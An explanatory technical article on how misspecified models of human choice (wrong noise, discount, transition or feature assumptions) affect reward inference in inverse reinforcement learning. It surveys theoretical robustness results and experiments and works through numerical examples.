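# Misspecified models in reward inference: signs, tests and evidence from real data

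## How a reward is inferred from behaviour, and what the inference assumes

Reward inference uses the behaviour of a person, an animal or a machine to work out what it wants. The result is a reward function, which gives each situation or outcome a number representing how much the agent wants it. The evidence may be a record of actions, such as the routes a driver took over a year, or a list of choices between pairs of options. When the evidence is a sequence of actions in some environment, researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They had in mind teaching a machine a skill by demonstration and finding out what reward a natural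 system is optimizing.

Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust (2026) recount in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The survey describes work from both fields. Researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Economists estimated the preferences of Danish car owners to predict the effect of a lower tax on new cars, a change with little precedent in the data. Both projects needed a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their actions.

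### States, policies and Q-values

The standard description of an agent's world has a set of states (such as a commuter's location and the time), a set of actions (such as boarding this train or waiting for the next), and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. A policy, written $\pi$, represents the agent's behaviour by giving the probability of each action in each state.

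Rewards arrive step by step, and later ones count for less. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 that is three steps away counts as 7.29. The total for a whole path is its return:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The quantity that does most of the work in IRL is the Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$. It is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on:

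$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

A Q-value combines the agent's immediate reward for an action with the value of what the action leads to. The agent's behaviour depends on the total, but the analyst wants to infer only the immediate reward.

### Three models of how wants produce behaviour

Most IRL algorithms rest on one of three behavioural models, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call standard in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The oldest, optimality, assumes that the agent takes only actions with the highest Q-value. This is often unrealistic because people make mistakes, and a single mistake in the data contradicts the model.

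Boltzmann rationality allows for slips. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but every action has some chance:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))}$$

The temperature parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows its choices approach optimality. Despite the name, $\beta$ corresponds to an inverse temperature in physics, so a high $\beta$ means little noise.

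Maximum causal entropy puts the randomness into the goal itself. The agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its policy spread out:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions, and $\alpha$ is the weight on it. The solution has the same exponential form as before, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$ and a "soft" Q-value in place of $Q^*$:

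$$Q_\alpha(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_\alpha(s',a')/\alpha\big)\right]$$

The Boltzmann-rational and entropy models differ when a task takes several steps. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses noisily but evaluates each action as if it would behave perfectly afterwards. Under the entropy model, states with several good continuations are worth more. With $\alpha = 1$, a state that offers two actions worth 10 each has a soft value of 10.69, while one that offers an action worth 10 and another worth 0 has a soft value of 10.00. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with two train routes, one direct and one that is slightly faster if the traveller misses no connection. Someone with limited ability to plan may well take the direct train, and the entropy term roughly captures that caution.

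Economists derive the maximum causal entropy formula from a different assumption. They assume that people always choose the best option, but that part of each payoff is random and seen only by the person choosing, not by the observer. Rawat and Rust find this more natural than assuming that people care about the entropy of their own policy. Both assumptions predict the same choices, so choice frequencies alone cannot show whether an odd choice was a mistake or had a hidden reason.

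### From 88 choices in 100 to a reward

Choices between pairs need no new theory. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human feedback as a Boltzmann choice from some set of options. For a demonstration, the set is every path the person could have taken. For a comparison it is just the two options on the table, and the formula shrinks to

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{\exp(\beta r_A)}{\exp(\beta r_A) + \exp(\beta r_B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta(r_A - r_B))}$$

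The Bradley-Terry model gives each option one score and assumes that the chance of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A reward function learned by fitting this model to data, usually with a neural network that computes the scores, is called a reward model.

Suppose someone picks A over B in 88 of 100 trials. The odds are 88 to 12, or about 7.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2. Rearranging the formula gives

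$$\beta(r_A - r_B) = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx 2$$

With $\beta = 1$, we infer that the person values A two units more than B. Because of sampling error in the 100 trials, the 95% interval for this gap runs from about 1.4 to 2.6. More trials would narrow it.

The inferred reward gap depends on the assumed model of choice, however many trials are collected. With $\beta = 2$, the same stable 88-to-12 split between A and B gives a gap of 1. Under the optimality model the gap would be zero, because an optimal agent never picks the worse option and so would choose both only if they were equally good.

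When choices have consequences over time, the log-odds give a difference in Q-values, and the analyst still has to infer rewards from that difference. Suppose A and B differ only in that A leads to a prize ten steps later, and again $\beta = 1$. The Q-values differ by 2, so the prize is worth $2/\gamma^{10}$, which is 2.2 with a discount factor of 0.99, 5.7 with 0.9 and 18.6 with 0.8.

### Rewards that count as the same

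Some differences between reward functions make no difference to what an agent should do, and an inference that gets only these wrong has not really gone wrong. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by it, and the ranking of policies stays put. Adding the same constant to every step also preserves the ranking, as long as the constant keeps arriving for ever, including after the task is over. (If it stops when the task ends, it becomes a bonus for dawdling.)

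A less obvious case is potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number. To turn a reward function $R_1$ into an equivalent one, $R_2$, add this amount to the reward for every step from a state $s$ to a state $s'$:

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along a path, after discounting, each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels against the $-\Phi(s)$ of the next step, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. Within a state, every action's Q-value changes by the same $-\Phi(s)$, so the choice probabilities under all three standard models are also unchanged, and no amount of behaviour from that environment could distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$. The constant shift is the special case in which $\Phi$ is the same in every state.

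Skalse and Abate prove that, for a given environment and discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected reward. Many IRL methods learn a reward that depends only on the state and the action. In such a reward, the shaping term must be averaged over the states the action can lead to, using the original environment's transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that two such rewards can produce the same behaviour in the original environment but different behaviour once the environment changes.

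### Where misspecification enters

An agent's true reward $R^*$ produces behaviour through some process $g$, which the inference algorithm models as $f$. The algorithm takes the behaviour $g(R^*)$ as input and searches for a reward $R_H$ that would produce the same behaviour under its model, so that $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. The model is misspecified if $f$ and $g$ differ. This definition comes from Skalse and Abate, whose $f$ includes the assumed transition function and discount factor as well as the rule for choosing actions.

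Practically every model of a person is misspecified by this standard, so the useful question is whether $R_H$ is false in a way that makes the inference unsound. A misspecified model can still support a sound inference. For agents that follow the entropy model, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that assuming the wrong noise level only rescales the reward. If the true inverse temperature is twice the assumed one, the learned reward is twice the true reward and still ranks every policy correctly. The rescaling is harmless unless someone compares or adds up the rewards of two people who differ in how noisily they choose.

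The model can be wrong about the person's decision rule, the environment or discount, what the person saw and could do, or the class of rewards to consider.

Standard IRL wrongly assumes that people choose actions by adding up reward over the entire future, when real foresight is short and varies with the situation. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, built a model in which the planning depth changes from state to state, and tested it on held-out episodes from two games. It predicted the next action correctly 64.7% of the time in a pedestrian-crossing game with 52 participants, against 54.9% for the standard method, and 71.8% against 62.9% in a highway-overtaking game with 47 participants. The reward it learned was consistent with the standard method's, so the wrong rule seems to have harmed the predictions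 here more than the inferred reward. Another common simplification is to assume that the person's policy never changes, which cannot be right for someone who is still learning the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling human error makes this assumption.

The usual assumption about the environment is that the agent's beliefs about what its actions lead to match the true probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. Professional tennis is a rare setting where this can be checked, because there is little doubt about the server's reward. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues, who attribute poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs about how serves affect the chance of winning. An IRL algorithm that assumes rational expectations would have to attribute those choices to noise or to an unusual preference for certain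 serves.

The assumed discount can mislead just as badly. In an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it to the last. Their standard model assumes that Alice is optimal apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it gives a very high probability that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. When she does finish, the model treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of how much she values finishing jumps back to about where it began. A second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a short delay now matters far more than the same delay later, a pattern psychologists have often found in people. This model never gives a high probability that Alice doesn't care about finishing.

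What the person saw matters because a choice can look foolish to anyone with different information. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the algorithm assumes the walker knew it was closed, the best explanation is that they like walking. The data may also lack something the person did see. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for healthcare data, where a near-optimal decision can look poor because the observation behind it is missing from the dataset.

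The inferred reward also depends on which options the analyst assumes the person had. For most behaviour nobody records the alternatives, so the analyst has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. Suppose B was out of stock in 60 of the 100 trials in the example. The person then had a real choice only 40 times and took A in 28 of those. Counting only those 40 trials lowers the log-odds of choosing A from 2 to 0.85, so more than half of the inferred preference for A came from B being out of stock.

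Finally, the true reward may lie outside the class of rewards being considered. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which keeps the problem manageable and works if the list of features is complete. If a driver avoids a road because it is steep and the list has only distance and traffic, the model has to attribute the avoidance to one of those. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) warns that such errors can bias the estimated reward and invalidate conclusions about what would happen under other conditions. More flexible rewards, such as neural networks, ease this problem but not the ones in the café and stockroom examples.

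### Copying behaviour and learning what someone wants

How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two motives for IRL. One is imitation, where the reward function is a means of building a machine that behaves like the demonstrator. The other is learning the demonstrator's actual preferences.

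A wrong model can do little harm if the goal is imitation. The algorithm picked $R_H$ so that $f(R_H)$ matches the observed behaviour, so running $R_H$ through the same $f$ in the same environment reproduces that behaviour, because any errors in the two cancel. The errors no longer cancel when the reward is used without $f$, as it always is when the goal is to learn what someone wants. If an analyst infers on day six that Alice places little value on her paper, a program that uses this reward to imitate her will put off the paper much as she does, but a program meant to serve her wants will take the paper off her calendar. A reward that merely reproduces past purchases is likewise not enough for the Danish tax study, which had to determine whether people would be better off.

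Imitation can fail too, if the environment changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward, learned from city traffic, fails to separate preferences from the way city traffic moves. The car may drive well in the city and badly in the countryside. People can see that failure by comparing the car's driving with a person's, but they can't check inferred preferences in the same way. Steinhardt and Evans stress that nobody observes human values directly, and that accurate prediction is a weak substitute. In their example, a person does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts the behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

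## Deciding which modelling errors would change the conclusion

Whether a modelling error matters depends on the decision the inferred reward is used to make. Suppose a driver passes two junctions on the way to work, one at a school and one at a bridge. A wrong turn loses the driver 1 unit of reward at the school and 2 at the bridge. The driver is alert at the school ($\beta = 4$) and tired at the bridge ($\beta = 1$), so the log-odds of turning the right way are 4 at the school and 2 at the bridge. An analyst who assumes $\beta = 1$ everywhere concludes that a wrong turn reduces reward by 4 at the school and 2 at the bridge.

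A program that uses this reward to plan the best route will choose the right turn at both junctions, because the driver turns the right way more often than not at each. But if roadworks make one wrong turn unavoidable and the program can choose where to make it, it will choose the bridge, where a wrong turn is actually worse.

### Two yardsticks for a good enough reward

Skalse and Abate define robustness in a way that covers both uses. As before, $f$ is the analyst's model, $g$ is the process that really produced the behaviour, and the algorithm returns some reward $R_H$ that fits. The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if every reward that fits is equivalent to the true one, whatever the true one happens to be:

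$$f(R_H) = g(R^*) \implies R_H \equiv R^*$$

The definition also requires that $f$ pass the same test when it is the correct model, and that $g$ never produce behaviour that is impossible under $f$. It assumes unlimited data, so it does not account for sampling error.

Two rewards are equivalent under the best-policy yardstick if they have the same optimal policies, and under the ranking yardstick if they put all policies in the same order. The driver's inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward but puts some of the others in a different order.

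If an algorithm will find the best policy and carry it out in the same environment, the inferred reward only has to identify the best policies correctly. But learning algorithms usually stop at a policy that is good but not the best, and sometimes the best policy becomes unavailable, as it did with the roadworks. In either case, the inferred reward also has to rank the other policies correctly.

### Errors that the standard models tolerate

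Skalse and Abate prove a lemma that makes the tolerable errors easy to find. Let $t$ be any change to a reward that is harmless by the chosen yardstick. If $f$ is sound when correct, the errors it tolerates are exactly those of the form

$$g(R) = f(t(R))$$

A modelling error is harmless if the person behaves as the analyst's model would predict for a reward that differs from their true reward only in ways that don't change the conclusion. A wrong temperature meets this condition because it only rescales the reward.

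The person who picks A over B in 88 trials of 100, a log-odds of 2, might also pick B over C in 73 of 100, a log-odds of 1. With an assumed $\beta$ of 1 and C set to zero, the inferred rewards for A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0. If the true $\beta$ is 2, the true rewards are half as large (1.5, 0.5 and 0), but the options keep the same order. Gambles do too. For example, a coin flip between A and C beats a certain B on both the inferred rewards (1.5 against 1) and the true ones (0.75 against 0.5). The error can change the decision when someone weighs the rewards against a cost measured on a separate scale. If replacing B with A costs 1.5 units, the inferred gap of 2 justifies the expense, but the true gap of 1 does not.

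Under the ranking yardstick, Boltzmann rationality is robust only to a wrong temperature. The temperature may depend on the person's reward, but it must be the same in every state, a condition the driver's example does not meet.

The best-policy yardstick allows far more modelling errors. The person may follow any rule that gives every action some chance and makes the action with the highest Q-value the most likely. Someone who does the best thing 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random meets this condition. Alice put off her paper day after day. If finishing early would have served her better, she fails the condition, because her most frequent action was not her best one, and a Boltzmann analyst will mistake it for the best.

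An agent that follows the maximum causal entropy model can also break the condition. Suppose one road leads to a single continuation worth 10.5 and another leads to two continuations worth 10 each. With $\alpha = 1$ and negligible discounting, the two continuations have a combined soft value of 10.69, so the agent takes that road slightly more often than the other. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly infers that this road leads to a better continuation. If the analyst assumes the entropy model instead, a wrong weight $\alpha$ is the only error that is harmless under the ranking yardstick.

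The optimality model tolerates no error under either yardstick. An analyst who assumes optimality treats the person's actions as the set of best actions, so a suboptimal habit in even one state distorts the inferred reward. Except in trivial cases, the analyst can't recover the ranking of policies even when the person really is optimal, because two rewards can have the same best policy but rank the rest differently.

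For an analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality, the theorems come to this:

| What is wrong | Best policies still right? | Ranking still right? |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature, by the same factor in every state | Yes | Yes |
| The temperature, by a factor that varies between states | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Some other noise, with the best action still the most frequent | Yes | Not guaranteed |
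| The most frequent action in some state is not the best | No | No |
| The discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The transition probabilities | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The last two rows hold for all three standard models. Skalse and Abate find the result for the discount surprising, because reinforcement learning researchers often choose a discount somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which one produced a given behaviour.

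### What a wrong discount does

Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.5 can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 in four steps. The later reward is worth $10 \times 0.5^4 = 0.625$ now, so the person takes the 1. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 multiplies the later reward by $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$, and concludes from the choice that this reward is below $1/0.81$, or about 1.23, when it is actually 10. If a program using this estimate could give the person either a reward of 2 or the reward of 10 immediately, it would give the 2.

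That calculation treats the person as optimal. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ would take the immediate reward about 59% of the time, and from that frequency the analyst would infer a later reward of 0.77. This is smaller than the immediate reward of 1, so the analyst would get even the order of the two rewards wrong.

For a single reward that arrives after $k$ steps, the inferred value is the true value multiplied by

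$$\left(\frac{\gamma_{\text{true}}}{\gamma_{\text{assumed}}}\right)^k$$

If the true discount factor is 0.90 but the analyst assumes 0.95, a reward four steps away looks 19% too small, and a reward fifty steps away looks about a fifteenth of its true size. The analyst can therefore roughly estimate the error from how far ahead the important rewards lie.

In general, a small mistake about the discount isn't guaranteed to do little harm over short delays, although this formula makes the error look gradual. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain why with a three-state environment in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. In a version with numbers added, a person at home can go straight to the office for a reward of 1 or stop at a café on the way. Reaching the café gives a reward of 2, and continuing to the office gives 0. The person's discount is 0.90 and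 $\beta$ is 1, so the log-odds of stopping at the café are 1.

The analyst assumes a discount of 0.91. The true rewards then fit the behaviour perfectly, but so does a reward function that gives −180 for reaching the café and 200 for going on to the office, because $-180 + 0.91 \times 200 = 2$. The two differ only by potential shaping, so the analyst cannot use the data to tell them apart. At the person's real discount of 0.90, the second function makes the detour worth $-180 + 0.90 \times 200 = 0$, less than the 1 for going straight to the office, so an error of 0.01 in the discount is enough to reverse the person's preference.

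This takes rewards of around 200 when the real stakes are 1. For any two different discounts, however close, some pair of rewards is large enough to do it, provided the person's actions affect what happens next.

### What wrong transition probabilities do

Mistakes about transition probabilities do similar damage, because an analyst can shift reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where a step right is equally likely to land directly right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Steps in the other three directions slip the same way.

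One hypothetical person gets a reward of 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any move that ends further left. A second gets −1 for moving directly right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, stepping right earns each of them 1 on average, stepping left earns −1, and stepping up or down earns 0, so they behave identically. On dry ground, where every step goes straight, the first prefers to step right and the second prefers to step left. An analyst who watches either person on the slippery grid but models it as dry ground will conclude that the person likes moving right.

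### Measuring the size of the error

A pass/fail test of a reward treats a small error the same as a large one. Skalse and Abate suspected in their earlier work that a nearly correct discount would give a nearly correct reward. In the 2024 follow-up, they tested this using a distance between reward functions. A distance of 0 means two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in reverse, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. Most pairs of rewards lie near 0.5.

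If the discount or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. But an error of any size in the temperature causes no distance.

In the follow-up, Skalse and Abate also consider people who behave almost exactly as the model predicts. They prove that no continuous behavioural model, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, can guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one just because every choice probability is very close to the prediction. The inferred reward could even be the exact reverse of the true one.

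The proof uses people who are close to indifferent. With $\beta = 1$, someone who values A over B by 0.01 picks A 50.25% of the time, and someone with an equally strong preference for B picks A 49.75% of the time. A modelling error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to mistake one for the other. Considering only rewards of a fixed overall size does not solve the problem, because potential shaping can make up most of that size while the part that affects behaviour stays tiny.

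These theorems rule out only a guarantee that a misspecified model will work for every possible true reward. As Skalse and Abate point out, a model fails the definition if it goes wrong for one such reward, even if it works for nearly all the others. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which proposes learning the link between behaviour and reward from data, therefore overstates the result in citing the earlier work as showing that a wrong behavioural model almost always produces an incorrect reward. Skalse and Abate also note that some of the negative results may disappear if the analyst can exclude in advance the rewards that cause the failures. For instance, if the analyst knows that only one transition carries any reward, the discount no longer affects which policies are best.

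### The case for gradual errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they also begin with a worst case. They measure the modelling error with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the person's and grows as the two differ more. They measure the reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters of the reward function.

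A worst-case theorem covers any environment with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset and any assumed model, one can construct a hypothetical person whose choice probabilities are as close to the model's as one likes, in every state and for every reward, and whose most likely actions are the ones observed. The squared error in the reward inferred for this person is still more than half the largest possible.

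In Hong and colleagues' example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the analyst observes only one action. The person greatly overvalues a very thin band of actions around the observed one, but only when the true reward parameter is close to 0. Because the band is so thin, the overall divergence is tiny, yet the only observation falls inside it, so the analyst infers a parameter close to 1. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that the analyst happened to record.

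Their main theorem excludes people like this by assuming strong log-concavity. As the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards, with a curvature of at least some positive number $c$. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action likely again. The expected error then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w^*}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\right]$$

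Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's policy, and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. The average on the right is over the states the person visits ($w^*$), so errors about situations that never arise don't affect the bound. Halving the modelling error halves the bound.

The strength of this guarantee depends on $c$. For a Boltzmann choice between two options with $\beta = 1$, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of picking one of them. Suppose the person picks A 88% of the time and the model, given the true reward, predicts 83%. The divergence is about 0.01. If the possible rewards keep all choice probabilities between 12% and 88%, $c$ is about 0.11, and the typical error in the reward gap is at most about 0.43, on a true gap of around 2. If the probabilities can reach 99%, $c$ falls to about 0.01 and the limit rises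 to 1.4, so the guarantee is weakest for people whose choices are nearly certain.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount can cause:

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

In this formula $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$ are the assumed and true discounts. A similar formula covers wrong transition probabilities. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discounts of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound on the divergence is 4.4, over four hundred times the 0.01 in the example of A and B. The bound is linear, but so steep that it guarantees little even when the assumed discount is only slightly wrong. The actual error may be much smaller, but only experiments can show whether it is.

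The first experiments used three small grids. A simulated person could walk past lava to a distant goal, whose value the analyst had to infer, or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The person either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too steeply, and the analyst assumed neither bias. In all three grids, a small divergence between the person and the analyst's model coincided with a small error in the goal's inferred value.

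The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The analyst had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how simulated pilots flew. Some pilots misjudged the engines' strength, and others had not finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten people and used it as the demonstrator. The analyst's model was a mixture of this imitation policy and a near-optimal pilot. As the imitation policy's share of the mixture grew, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank.

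This last result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The series of models ends at the demonstrator's own policy, so the error was bound to be small by the end. The experiment adds only that the error did not become large at the models in between. A model that researchers improve by studying people may not approach the truth so directly. In every experiment, the analyst also had to infer only one number and knew everything else about the reward.

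### When the bias is of the wrong kind

The divergence between model and person may also be large. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with larger and more systematic biases, such as short planning horizons, optimism and loss aversion. They built each bias by changing one part of the equation that defines the value of an action. Simulation let them compare the inferred reward with the true one.

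The main tests used 20 random environments with 64 possible reward functions each. After watching the simulated person, the analyst assigned each reward function a probability. The score was the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true one, so lower is better. An analyst who ignores the behaviour and treats all 64 as equally likely scores 4.16. An analyst who becomes confident in the wrong reward function and gives the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores 6.9.

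Analysts who wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice did very badly, and Chan and colleagues conclude that it can be better to skip the inference and keep one's prior beliefs. In one of their grids, for example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann choice thinks the person considered both, and infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

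In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann choice. Analysts who modelled short-sighted people with the wrong kind of short-sightedness, assuming a steep discount when the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead or the reverse, also did better than those who assumed Boltzmann choice.

A correctly modelled bias could even reveal more about a person's reward than rational behaviour. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the analyst learned almost nothing about their rewards. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently when they cared enough about speed, so the analyst's uncertainty fell by half.

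### How the results fit together

These findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Skalse and Abate ask whether an inference is safe for every possible reward. Hong and colleagues study the expected error for the person's actual reward when the model is close. Chan and colleagues simulate models that are far off.

The two papers also make different assumptions about ambiguity. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best. This excludes cases like the café, where rewards of 2 and 0 fit exactly as well as −180 and 200. Skalse and Abate's results on discounts and transition probabilities depend on such cases. They object that many rewards fit equally well in most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often strong log-concavity holds. The objection has some merit, since Hong and colleagues themselves describe a three-by-three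 grid where strong log-concavity fails. In that grid, going up is the best move when a reward is low, stops being best in a middle range, and becomes best again when the reward is high.

However, the rewards in the café example are hard to believe, since few people lose 180 by entering a café and gain 200 by leaving it. An analyst who can justify a narrower class of rewards, such as a few features with moderate weights, may be in a situation much closer to the grid experiments. The analyst has to justify this restriction from knowledge of the person and the task, because all these rewards fit the data equally well.

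The two camps also measure error in the reward differently, one by squared distance and the other by ranking. If one person prefers A by 0.01 and another prefers B by 0.01, their rewards are almost identical by squared distance but opposite by ranking. Skalse and Abate criticize squared distance for this reason, and also because it counts a harmless rescaling of the reward as a large error. For a single choice between A and B, though, squared distance seems the better guide, since a wrong pick lowers the person's reward by only 0.01. Ranking matters more when a program will search many policies for the one with the highest inferred reward and apply it repeatedly.

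Data from a different environment can remove the ambiguity that more data from the same one would leave. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds on earlier proofs that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities can be enough. Its algorithm chooses the conditions in which to watch the demonstrator next, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. If the analyst assumes an optimal demonstrator and the real one falls slightly short, the guarantees still hold, with an added error proportional to the shortfall. This result assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that both the analyst and the demonstrator have the right transition probabilities.

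## Reading the fit: warning signs, and what a good fit does not show

Nobody knows a real person's true reward, so an analyst has to look for signs of modelling errors in the fitted model. Some errors show up there, but others don't, so even a model that fits perfectly can be wrong.

### Errors that cluster in a few situations

The Boltzmann model assumes that people sometimes make mistakes, so scattered wrong predictions are no cause for concern, but clusters of them are. Suppose a route model with two features, distance and traffic, predicts that a driver will keep to the main road 80% of the time at each of ten junctions. With 100 recorded passes through each junction, sampling error should keep the observed share between about 72% and 88%. At nine junctions the share is close to 80%, but at the tenth it is 40%. Overall accuracy drops only from 80% to 76%, so the analyst will probably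 miss the problem unless they compare predictions with choices at each junction.

The likely causes are local. The main road may be steep there, which the features don't capture, or the driver may wrongly believe that it is usually jammed. The driver may also have seen something that the dataset doesn't record. But chance alone would put about ten of 200 junctions outside the expected range. The same junctions would rarely stand out by chance on both odd and even dates, so the analyst can check whether they do. A few weeks of roadworks would make a junction stand out on both, but only over a run of consecutive days.

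This sign appears only if the model is too rigid to fit the odd behaviour. A reward with a separate number for every turn at every junction would fit the tenth junction exactly, by making the side road more rewarding there. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, say that it generally tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, even when that isn't the best action. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, an algorithm that learns goals from key presses might infer that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords intends to reset them again and again.

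### Varying an assumed parameter

A parameter sweep repeats the inference with a range of values for something the analyst had to assume, such as the discount factor. In the example of the 88-to-12 split, the inferred value of the prize ten steps away was 5.7 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 2.2 with 0.99. Whether the model predicts that the person would choose that prize over one known to be worth 4, if both were available now, therefore depends on the assumed discount factor.

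The answer changes at a discount factor of about 0.93. An analyst with good reason to think that the true value is below 0.9 can conclude that the person would choose the distant prize, but one who can't exclude 0.99 can't. The shift shows that the answer depends on an assumption that the analyst has to defend by other means. It isn't evidence that the model is wrong, because a correct model's answer would shift in the same way. If the inferred reward doesn't change, that shows only that it doesn't depend on the parameter the analyst varied.

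Sweeping the temperature $\beta$ should change the conclusions less. With unlimited data, a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the reward, so the analyst should compare the order of the options and the ratios of the gaps between them rather than the raw numbers. If the order changes, one likely cause is a shortage of data, because many methods combine the data with a prior, and $\beta$ determines how much weight each observed action gets relative to that prior.

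Suppose the prior for the reward gap between A and B is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the person picks A once. The most probable gap is about 0.40 if the analyst assumes $\beta = 1$ and 0.46 if the analyst assumes $\beta = 5$. Although these gaps are similar, the first analyst uses theirs to predict a 60% chance that the person will pick A next time, and the second predicts 91%. If the choice of A was a slip, the second analyst's prediction is much further off.

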